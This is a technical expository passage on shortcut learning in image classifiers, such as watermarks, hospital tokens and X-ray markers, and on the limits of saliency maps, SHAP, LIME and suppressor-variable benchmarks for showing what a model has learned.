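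An unrelated feature can also win because it is easier to learn. Geirhos and colleagues point to evidence that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error, favours simple functions. They add that the usual measure of error, cross-entropy, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. The reason is visible in the derivative. If $p$ is the probability the network gives to cancer and $y$ is 1 for cancer and 0 otherwise, the derivative of the error with respect to the network's score is

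$$p - y.$$

Once the timestamp has raised $p$ to 0.99 on the cancer scans, the derivative there is only $-0.01$, so a lesion detector that develops more slowly gets almost no training signal from them. Scans on which the timestamp predicts the wrong label still produce large errors, which push the network towards using the lesion, but a large network can also reduce these errors by memorising those scans.

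More data of the same kind often doesn't fix the problem. If photographers mostly find cows on grass, most of a million cow photographs will show grass, and a network can still use the grass to identify cows.

Chance also plays a part. D'Amour and colleagues stress that retraining a network on the same data often doesn't give even roughly the same defect. Their BERT models had the same design and the same data but differed in how much they used gender. The results of testing one trained model may therefore not hold for its replacement.

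### Horses, pneumonia and COVID-19

A well-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image as a list of numbers, which then goes to a linear classifier.

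On horses, the Fisher vector classifier and the network had almost the same average precision (80.45% and 81.60%), a measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above the rest. But the network's heatmap covered the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was strongest in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright watermark. No one had noticed the watermark for almost a decade. It also appeared in the test pictures, so it helped the classifier there too.

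The heatmaps suggested that the Fisher vector classifier relied on a watermark to identify horses, and Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by editing pictures. When they erased the watermark from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled it a horse, but the network's prediction stayed the same. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

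The watermark cannot account for the whole score, because most of the horse pictures lacked it. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the classifier's heatmaps automatically and found that some centred on the horse and rider, some on hurdles and other riding scenery, and some on the watermark. The classifier therefore used the watermark for only some inputs. The neural network also relied on an unrelated feature, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding that the developers had added to make pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed the network's use of padding when they looked through the heatmaps by eye.

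An example from chest X-rays is closer to the timestamp case. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested how well pneumonia classifiers transferred between hospitals, using 158,323 X-rays from three institutions. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a classifier did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could use this to guess well whether a patient had pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

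COVID-19 classifiers could rely on unrelated features even more easily. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, assembled their data the way several earlier teams had. The positive images were 408 X-rays from journal figures and websites, and the negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. A network trained on these images did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

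DeGrave and colleagues tested some other explanations for the drop. Simpler models transferred no better. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so the drop wasn't just due to the Spanish cases being harder to see.

They then tested the letter that X-rays often carry to show which side of the body is which. The style of this marker differed between the sources. The researchers swapped the markers of one positive and one negative image. The network's log-odds for COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which lowers the odds by a factor of about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which raises them about a millionfold. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score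 as much.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for such cues in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. Each "detective" is a network that tests for one image property. If it can tell positive from negative images, that property is available as a shortcut. The detectives could distinguish the classes by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This is good evidence in favor of careful curation, but the method only covers cues that someone has built a detective for, and a given model may not use every available shortcut.

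### Do current models still do this?

Chest X-ray models have since grown much larger, and some are now foundation models, which learn from broad data before developers apply them to particular tasks. *RoentMod* (2025) tests several of these models with an image generator that adds one disease to a healthy patient's X-ray. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, shouldn't make a hernia look more likely. In every model, adding one disease changed the predicted probabilities of all the other diseases tested, and *RoentMod* concludes that all the models probably use shortcuts.

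The foundation model Ark+ showed the least reliance on shortcuts, yet adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other finding, with percentile increases of 20% to 58%. The effect was stronger in another foundation model, ElixrB, particularly for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs.

These results are less clear-cut than those from the marker swap. Some lung diseases occur together or look alike, so it might be legitimate for a model to raise its estimate of one when an image shows signs of another. Both foundation models also tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever disease the generator had added. This could be a shortcut, but the models would produce the same results if they were reacting to traces left by the generator.

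For general models that handle both images and text, the main difficulty is knowing which accidental correlations to test for. *SPELUNKA* (2026) calls finding them "an ongoing challenge", because nobody has a list of them in advance. *MVI-Bench* (2025) pairs normal images with misleading ones and finds some cases of reliance on accidental correlations, though these cases make up a very small part of the benchmark. It also criticises existing visual question-answering tests for checking whether the answer is correct but not whether it is based on what the image shows.

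### Testing the model without an explanation

Several tests, which D'Amour and colleagues call stress tests, can show what a model has learned without using an attribution method. These tests support different conclusions.

**Paired inputs.** The tester makes two inputs that differ in one feature and compares the outputs. If the output changes, the feature affects the model on that input, provided the edit changed nothing else that matters. DeGrave and colleagues' random patches help check this condition by showing how much the output changes when the tester disturbs another part of the image. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the model ignores the feature. The model in the table that accepts either feature behaves like the OR example, so on a scan with both features the tester would have to remove both to see any change.

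A tester can also put two cues in conflict to see which one the model follows. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, which standard image networks labelled an elephant. The X-ray models can be tested the same way, with scans whose timestamps always indicate the wrong class. A score of 0% on these scans is stronger evidence that a model relies on the timestamp than the 50% that the timestamp model gets with randomised timestamps. A model could drop to 50% merely because the editing disrupted its predictions, but it has to track the timestamp to be wrong every time.

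The test shows which cue has more influence, but not that the other cue has none. Suppose a model codes each feature as $+1$ if present and $-1$ if absent, doubles the timestamp value, adds the lesion value, and returns "cancer" when the total is positive. Its answer follows the timestamp whenever the two cues conflict. But on a scan with a timestamp, a lesion raises the total from 1 to 3, so it could change the decision if the timestamp were faint.

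One test shows the model a single region of the image, such as the background or the object. A high score proves that the model can use that region when the rest is missing, but not that it uses it when the whole image is present. For example, if both hospitals print a stamp, each with its own wording, a model could follow the stamp whenever it finds one and look for a lesion only when it doesn't. This model would score 100% on images cropped to the lungs, but on complete scans it would score 95% without ever using the lesion. This limitation is one reason the dog-and-bird model described earlier remained ambiguous.

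A low score is also ambiguous because the blacked-out area may have lowered it, like the black square over the lesion described earlier. Zhou and colleagues point out that removing an object can also leave information about it in the image. For example, if the tester removes a dog from a photograph to isolate the background, the hole still shows the dog's shape.

Zhou and colleagues propose a calculation that avoids strange images by using only intact ones. To estimate the accuracy a model could achieve from the lesion alone, one would compare its answer on one scan with the correct label of another, chosen at random from scans with the same lesion status. On the ordinary X-rays, this gives the timestamp model 95% for the lesion, even though the model ignores it, because scans with the same lesion status usually have the same timestamp status too. Zhou and colleagues use the calculation on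 datasets whose labels they have partly reassigned to weaken such correlations, where it is more informative about the model.

The most demanding test uses a new test set that changes as much as possible except the labelling rule. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, used this test because they didn't trust heatmaps to show what their networks had learned. They trained convolutional networks to tell whether a triangle pointed upwards, then tested them on pentagons made by cutting a vertical slice out of the middle of each triangle. In another task, networks learned to tell drawings of triangular-headed foxes from drawings of round-headed cats, and the test images kept only the triangles and circles.

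Each result is an average over 30 networks that learned from labels alone, with equal numbers of examples from each class.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 triangles | Pentagons | 56.1% |
| 50 triangles | Pentagons | 71.3% |
| 100 triangles | Pentagons | 67.3% |
| 50 foxes and cats | Triangles and circles | 58.7% |
| 500 foxes and cats | Triangles and circles | 76.4% |
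| 1,000 foxes and cats | Triangles and circles | 84.6% |

Tao and Shokri take the low scores to mean that the networks often learned the wrong rule. That is the most likely explanation, but a network that learned the right rule for triangles could also score low if its way of recognising which direction a triangle points doesn't carry over to pentagons.

A high score is more informative, because the model must be using something that still predicts the diagnosis after the change, though this may include shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, it can raise the score at both. They therefore suspect that even the performance their models kept in Spain was partly due to shortcuts. The timestamp model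 would also pass at a third hospital, with new patients and new machines, if the cancer ward there stamped its scans too.

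## Whether an explanation that names the true cause shows the model learned it

Editing scans or collecting new ones takes time, while an attribution method produces a heatmap in seconds. When the heatmap lands on the lesion, it is tempting to skip the other tests and conclude that the classifier detects cancer in the right way. Written out in full, the reasoning is:

1. The correct label depends on the lesion.
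2. The explanation of the model's output marks the lesion.
3. The explanation method marks only features that the model uses.
4. Therefore the model uses the lesion.
5. Therefore the model has learned the labelling rule.

The labelling rule matters only at the last step. If the method marks only what the model uses, a mark on any feature shows that the model uses it. The labelling rule does give a reason to expect the model to use the lesion, since an accurate model must use something that predicts the label, but that reason doesn't depend on the heatmap.

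The designer of a synthetic dataset guarantees that the label depends on the intended cause, but it can be hard to tell whether an explanation marks that cause. A heatmap scores pixels, and the pixels that show a lesion also show its brightness and edges. A model that responds to any bright spot, including a metal clip, could therefore produce the same heatmap on a scan of a lesion as a model that learned to recognize lesions.

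### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

The weakest premise is that the method marks only what the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the much more modest requirement that the heatmap should depend on what the model has learned.

One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until no learned weights remained. After each step, the new heatmap was compared with the original. A second version randomised one layer at a time while keeping the learned weights in all the others. The networks were Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or small pictures of clothing.

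Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed substantially, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, however many layers were random. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM heatmap. For a network that had learned to estimate children's ages from skeletal X-rays, the Guided Backprop heatmap was virtually indistinguishable from the one for the same network when all its weights were random.

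The results for integrated gradients, and for a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input, depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps. After they randomized several blocks of layers, a bird's outline was still visible and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores was still similar. But when the comparison included whether each score was positive or negative, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The heatmaps did depend on the weights, but a viewer could easily miss this. On MNIST, the outline persists because the background pixels are zero. Multiplying by the input gives them a score of zero whatever the network has learned, so the digit's shape remains visible.

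In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess the labels of new pictures. Yet for a picture of a 0, Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer would have seen a sensible explanation from a network that had learned nothing about what makes a 0.

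Adebayo and colleagues compare such heatmaps to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no trained model. They show how the resemblance can arise in a network that slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Let $a$ be 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the output $l$ at pixel $(i,j)$ is then

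$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}.$$

In a uniform region, $a$ has the same value everywhere, so all the pixels get the same gradient. Near an edge, $a$ changes, and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random. A lesion has edges, so this kind of heatmap could outline it regardless of what the classifier had learned.

A method must pass these tests before its explanations can support the inference that the model learned the true cause, but a method that passes might still mark the wrong features. The survey *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) therefore calls sensitivity to the model's weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

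### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures distorted the weight test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, so accurate heatmaps of the random and trained networks could look alike.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the heatmaps for a trained network and a random one ought to differ. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to spot the incomplete ones. In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99% test accuracy. The third task paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from a fixed group of five classes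 determined the label. In all three tasks, Guided Backprop gave visibly different heatmaps for trained and random networks. In the pictures with two objects, the trained network's heatmap fell on the object that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation tests give no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backprop.

Their evidence is mostly example heatmaps that they judged by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned against. They also assume, as they explain in a footnote, that high accuracy is possible only if the network uses one kind of object and ignores the other. A network that names digits correctly despite random added shapes must be using the digits, since the shapes carry no information about them, but it could still be slightly sensitive to the shapes. The assumption is less secure for the photographs, where test accuracy was only about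 77%.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the weight test to rank methods. They blurred the patches that each method scored highest and measured how far the network's class score fell. Guided Backprop did much better on this test than plain gradients or integrated gradients, the reverse of their order on the weight test.

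One reason for the reversal is noise. A common measure of similarity between heatmaps $A$ and $B$, the structural similarity index, includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + c}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + c},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $c$ is a constant. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would have a covariance of about zero. If $c$ is small compared with the variances, the index would also be close to zero, which counts as an excellent result in the weight test. Plain gradients of deep networks are noisy, and they get some of the same advantage.

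The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing built on them can, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, the network's class scores still correlated with the originals, so a faithful heatmap should also have stayed similar.

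Binder and four of the co-authors had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that does badly on the weight test and well on the blurring test. Their argument about the lower layers holds regardless of this connection. They accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanations, but they would use the weight test only to pass or fail a method.

The argument about lower layers doesn't apply to the heatmaps of children's bones, because the random network had no trained layers left. Yona and Greenfeld's argument might apply, since a skeletal X-ray shows little besides bones. But a heatmap that looks the same for a trained network and a random one isn't evidence of what the trained network learned, even if it describes both correctly.

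### Explanations that a developer has manipulated

A developer can also design a model to produce misleading explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploit the fact that both methods run the model on altered copies of the input, which tend to look unlike real data. They trained a detector to recognise the copies and used it to switch between two classifiers:

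$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the test on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants from a Florida county, $f$ predicted reoffending from race alone. The harmless classifier $\psi$ used an invented feature uncorrelated with race. Real defendants received racist predictions from $f$, while LIME mostly received predictions from $\psi$. For one defendant, adding $\psi$ changed LIME's weight for race from −0.42 to 0 and its weight for the invented feature from 0 to 0.42.

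LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every held-out case in COMPAS and in a dataset on crime in US communities, and for 91% of cases in a German credit dataset, where $f$ used gender. The disguise worked less well against SHAP. With one harmless feature, it removed race or gender from first place in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. When $\psi$ combined two invented features, it did so in 67% of cases for COMPAS and 71% for the crime data. The classifier disguised against SHAP also agreed with $f$ on only 75% to 91% of held-out cases, compared with 100% for the one disguised against LIME.

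A dishonest vendor could do the same with the timestamp model by making it switch to detecting lesions whenever part of a scan is greyed out. LIME would then mark the lesion. This would be right in a sense, because the model does use the lesion on LIME's altered scans, but the inference holds only if the model uses the lesion on real scans.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* proposes a score called AXE that doesn't use altered inputs. For each prediction, AXE takes the explanation's top-ranked features and finds the real examples most similar on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output from the model's outputs for those examples. The score is the share of these predictions that match the model's actual output, so an explanation scores well if its top features are enough to predict what the model does.

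The researchers tested AXE on ten disguised classifiers built with Slack and colleagues' method. Explanations naming race or gender scored between 0.955 and 1, while those naming a harmless feature scored between 0.68 and 0.77, so AXE ranked the correct explanation higher every time. A score based on perturbing the most important features failed for three of the ten classifiers, and one based on perturbing the least important features failed for seven. Rawal and colleagues present the same results again in 2026, so the later paper isn't a replication.

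The perfect record comes from an easy version of the problem. The researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, each naming a single top feature, and most of the harmless features had no correlation with race, but a shortcut correlates with the true cause. For the timestamp model, an explanation naming the timestamp would get an AXE score of 100%. One naming the lesion would get about 95% if AXE used enough neighbours, because the two features usually agree. The correct explanation would still score higher, but anyone who scored only the lesion explanation would probably accept it. If the timestamp and lesion always agreed, both explanations would score 100%.

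### How much a match should change the estimate

No method guarantees that it marks only what the model uses, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often the method marks the lesion when the model doesn't use it. Suppose a hospital thinks that its classifier is equally likely to be the lesion model or the timestamp model. The method marks the lesion 90% of the time for the lesion model and a fraction $r$ of the time for the timestamp model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model uses the lesion, given a match, is

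$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times r} = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + r}.$$

| How often the method marks the lesion for the timestamp model | Probability of the lesion model after a match | Probability after no match |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.10 |

If $r$ is 90%, the heatmap is worthless as evidence, and Guided Backprop on the skeletal X-rays is close to this case. If $r$ is 60%, a match raises the probability only from 50% to 60%, while no match lowers it to 20%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. If the hospital had noticed the timestamps and gave the lesion model only a 10% chance, a match would raise this to about 67% even with $r$ at 5%.

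More heatmaps may not help much. If two methods with independent errors and an $r$ of 60% both marked the lesion, the probability would rise from 0.50 to 0.69. But integrated gradients and gradient-times-input both multiply by the input, so their errors may not be independent. Extra scans don't help either if the method goes wrong in the same way on every scan for a given model.

To measure $r$, researchers need models known not to use the true cause. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) comes close with graph neural networks, which classify sets of linked nodes such as molecules. Each graph in its dataset combines a small pattern, which determines the label, with a larger base. In a biased version of the data, the base also predicted the label. For a network trained on the biased version, the explanation method PGExplainer still marked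 mostly the pattern, much as it did for an unbiased network. This suggests that PGExplainer has a high $r$, though the biased network may still have used the pattern to some extent.

### From using the lesion to following the labelling rule

A model that uses the lesion may still give it little weight. The classifier described earlier, which doubles the timestamp value and adds the lesion value, uses both but follows the timestamp whenever they conflict. A heatmap that marked the lesion would correctly identify something the model uses, but the hospital would still have a model that follows the timestamp in those conflicts.

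To show that a model relies mainly on the lesion, a tester has to compare the sizes of the two influences. The scores described earlier that check only signs and rankings don't measure those sizes.

A model that relies only on the lesion may still compute the wrong function of it. Suppose the correct label is "cancer" when a lesion is at least 10 millimetres wide, and the training scans contain only lesions under 6 or over 14 millimetres. A model with a cut-off at 7 millimetres and another with a cut-off at 13 would both label every training scan correctly, and faithful heatmaps would mark the lesion for both. But they would disagree about every patient with a lesion between 7 and 13 millimetres. A feature attribution would not reveal this error, because it shows where the model's evidence is but not how the model uses it.

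### Faithful explanations that don't match

A low score against the labelling rule can also be misleading. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber and colleagues (2021) describe several ways this comparison can go wrong for graph neural networks.

Redundant evidence can make a faithful explanation score lower than an unfaithful one. A popular benchmark plants a "house" in each graph, made of a square of four nodes with a fifth node as the roof, and uses all five as the reference answer. But *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) points out that the square or the triangle under the roof may be enough for a correct prediction. If a network uses only the triangle, a faithful explanation would mark three nodes and get an intersection over union of 3/5, while an unfaithful one that marked the whole house would score 1. Similarly, if a scan has two lesions and the model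 needs only one, a faithful heatmap may miss half of the radiologist's outline.

Another problem is that bias terms, which are fixed numbers a network adds whatever the input, can make one class the default answer. *DT+GNN* (2022), which builds graph networks that people can read as decision trees, gives an example in which every graph contains either a house or a cycle (a ring of nodes). The network learned to recognise houses and labelled everything else a cycle. When it predicts "cycle", it has found no house, so there is no positive evidence for an explanation to mark, even though the reference answer is still the ring.

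A network's architecture can also favour a different way of reaching the correct label. In another *DT+GNN* example, the network must distinguish nodes in a cycle from nodes in a tree. It first finds nodes with exactly two neighbours, then nodes connected to those, which is enough to separate the classes. An explanation that marked the whole cycle would include nodes the network didn't need.

The reference answer is sometimes not the true cause. Several papers on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, treat a nitrogen dioxide group as the correct explanation. *DT+GNN* objects that every molecule in the dataset has this group. If so, the group's presence can't distinguish the classes, and an explanation that marks it doesn't show that the model learned the true cause.

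These cases weaken the right-hand column of the table above. A missing match is evidence against the lesion model only to the extent that faithful explanations of lesion models usually match, and the 90% figure is an assumption that they do.

### Evidence that completes the inference

To check whether an explanation that marks the lesion is evidence that the model uses it, researchers can train models known to ignore lesions and measure how often the method marks one anyway. They should use similar scans and a similar network, because Yona and Greenfeld showed how much the results depend on the task. Alternatively, they can test the model directly, using the erasures and conflicting cues described earlier.

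*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* recommends reporting accuracy to check that the model has learned the intended reasoning. High accuracy is good evidence of this only if nothing else in the data predicts the label, as with the digits and random shapes.

The final step needs scans in which lesions of every relevant size, including sizes missing from the training data, appear independently of timestamps and other cues. If the model correctly labels 300 such scans chosen at random, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on scans of that kind is below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would label all 300 correctly only about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$). This would show that the model's outputs follow the labelling rule on those scans. To show that it reaches them by the same steps as the rule, researchers would have to intervene on its internal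 neurons.

Given this evidence, the hospital no longer needs the heatmap to show that the model uses lesions. A heatmap is more useful at the start, when nobody knows which feature to erase. Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps to find the watermark on the horse pictures, then showed that the classifier depended on the watermark by erasing it.

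## Features a model uses that carry no information about the label

The watermark on the horse pictures helped the classifier because it was more common in pictures of horses. A model can also gain accuracy from a feature that is equally common in every class. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, so sex alone gives no information about who is ill. The disease raises the level of a blood marker by 1 unit, from 12 to 13 in men and from 10 to 11 in women. Any single cut-off on the marker will misclassify someone, because a sick woman's level is lower than a healthy man's. A model that also uses the patient's sex can compare the marker with the healthy level for that sex and diagnose everyone correctly.

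Sex is a suppressor variable here because the model uses it to remove variation in the marker that is unrelated to the disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of this example to show how an explanation can mislead. A doctor who sees sex listed as important may conclude that the disease is more common in one sex. Similarly, a network can use the background of a photograph to estimate how bright the lighting was and correct the brightness of the object.

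### Two small examples

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, reduce the problem to two features. In Example A, the label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2.$$

$H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed noise with mean zero, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$. Only $X_1$ depends on the label. But $X_2$ carries information about the noise in $X_1$, and the best estimate of that noise is $(c s_1/s_2)X_2$. Subtracting it gives

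$$X_1 - \frac{c s_1}{s_2} X_2 = Y + \left(H_1 - \frac{c s_1}{s_2} H_2\right).$$

The noise left in the bracket has variance $s_1^2(1-c^2)$, which is the lowest that subtracting any multiple of $X_2$ can achieve. The best classifier therefore answers $+1$ when the left-hand side is positive. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, its weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c s_1/s_2)^2}}, \qquad w_2 = -\frac{c s_1}{s_2}\, w_1.$$

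With unit variances and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are about 0.78 and −0.62. A classifier that uses only $X_1$ is right with probability $\Phi(1)$, or about 84%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A classifier that uses only $X_2$ does no better than chance. Using both features cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to $\sqrt{1 - 0.64} = 0.6$, which raises accuracy to $\Phi(1/0.6)$, or about 95%.

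In Example B, $X_2$ is again independent of the label, and $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best model adds its inputs, because $X_1 + X_2 = Y$. It weights both equally, but its output always equals the label and so is independent of $X_2$ across the data. Haufe and colleagues think examples like this cast doubt on what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues say that an attribution method has the statistical association property if it gives importance to a feature only when that feature is statistically associated with the label:

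$$\text{the method marks } X_j \text{ as important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \text{ and } Y \text{ are not independent}.$$

They present this as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a useful explanation. A method that marks $X_2$ in either example fails the condition, while one that marks the timestamp on the X-rays meets it, because timestamps correlate with cancer in the training scans.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common explanation methods return for Example A. A case with label $+1$ might have features $X_1 = -0.2$ and $X_2 = -1$. $X_1$ alone points to the wrong class, but the correction from $X_2$ raises the model's output to 0.47, which gives the right class.

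| Method | Score for $X_1$ | Score for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (LIME gives the same up to scaling) | 0.78 | −0.62 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | −0.16 | 0.62 |
| Interventional SHAP | −0.16 | 0.62 |
| Observational SHAP | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1.06 | 0 |

The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, and LIME's linear fit recovers the same weights. Integrated gradients scores each feature as its weight times the difference between the input and the baseline, because the gradient is constant along the path. (Wilming and colleagues print a formula with squared inputs, which doesn't follow from the definition, but the score for $X_2$ is non-zero either way.) Interventional SHAP gives the same scores here, because it uses the feature's mean in place of the baseline and both are zero. Observational SHAP also gives $X_2$ a non-zero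 score, because once $X_1$ is known, learning $X_2$ changes the expected output.

The covariance in the last row is zero for $X_2$ because the model has subtracted exactly the part of the noise that varies with $X_2$. The Pattern method is based on this covariance and reports how each feature varies with the model's output across the training data. The other methods in the table, apart from observational SHAP, account little or not at all for how the features vary together.

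Ignoring low scores doesn't solve the problem. If the noise correlation is −0.8 and the variances are 1 for $H_1$ and 0.15 for $H_2$, the weight of the suppressor, $X_2$, is more than twice that of $X_1$. Wilming and colleagues warn that a reader could conclude that $X_2$ is twice as important. Part of the difference comes from scale, because a feature that varies less needs a larger weight to cancel the same noise. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation gives 0.62 for $X_1$ and 0.35 for $X_2$. This reverses the ranking, but $X_2$ still has a substantial score.

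An explanation that names $X_2$ would also easily pass a perturbation test of faithfulness. In the version with unit variances, shuffling the values of $X_2$ lowers the model's accuracy from 95% to about 78%, because the model still subtracts $X_2$, which is now irrelevant noise. That is lower than the 84% available from $X_1$ alone.

### Two benchmarks

Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark around the association property, using 8×8-pixel images. The class determines the sign of a faint pattern with blobs at the upper left and lower left. A distractor, whose strength is unrelated to the class, adds blobs at the upper left and upper right, and correlated noise covers the whole image. A classifier can read the distractor's strength from the upper right and subtract it from the upper left, so the upper-right pixels act as suppressors.

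They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. They scored each explanation by how well it ranked the pixels of the class pattern above all others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random. At the highest signal strength the classifiers were almost perfect, but LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP did moderately well, and the Pattern method and three related ones came close to 1. Some methods gave less importance to the lower left, where the class pattern was free of the distractor, than to the upper right, where there was no class pattern.

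The winning methods had a built-in advantage because the reference answer consisted of the pixels associated with the label, and these methods measure how pixels vary with the output of a classifier that is nearly always right. Wilming and colleagues note that the covariance between each pixel and the label, which can be computed without a model, would be enough for an optimal score on this benchmark. A high score therefore doesn't show that a method describes the classifier, although the benchmark can show that a method highlights suppressors. One of the winners, PatternNet, produced heatmaps for single images that closely matched its average heatmap and barely resembled the images themselves.

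Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to neural networks and 64×64 images containing tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. They set four problems:

- In the linear problem, the image has a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- The multiplicative problem has the same shapes in the same places, but they scale the background instead of adding to it.
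- In the moving problem, the T or L can appear anywhere, in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR problem, both shapes are always present. The class depends on whether they have the same sign (both added to the background or both subtracted) or opposite signs.

Each problem had three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and ImageNet photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels share noise, so a network can use pixels just outside a shape to reduce the noise inside it. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images per dataset and trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one, plus a linear classifier for the linear problem. Average test accuracy ranged from 85.8% to 100%. They compared 16 attribution methods with four baselines that do not use the model, including a Laplace filter, which detects edges. One score was the share of total importance assigned to the shapes.

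In most settings, explanations scored lower on smoothed noise than on independent noise. On smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method in the moving and XOR problems. The two networks had almost the same accuracy on moving shapes over smoothed noise (99.5% and 100%), but their explanations scored very differently. PatternNet and a related method, both designed partly to deal with suppressors, did well on the linear problem but much worse when the shapes moved.

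Suppressors may not account for the whole drop, because Clark and colleagues also adjusted the strength of the shapes to keep the problems solvable. In the moving problem, the shapes had a weight of 0.575 on independent noise but only 0.375 on smoothed noise. The edge detector's success is also weaker evidence against the explanation methods than it seems. A sharp shape on a smooth background contains most of the edges in the picture, so an edge detector can find the shape without explaining anything about the network.

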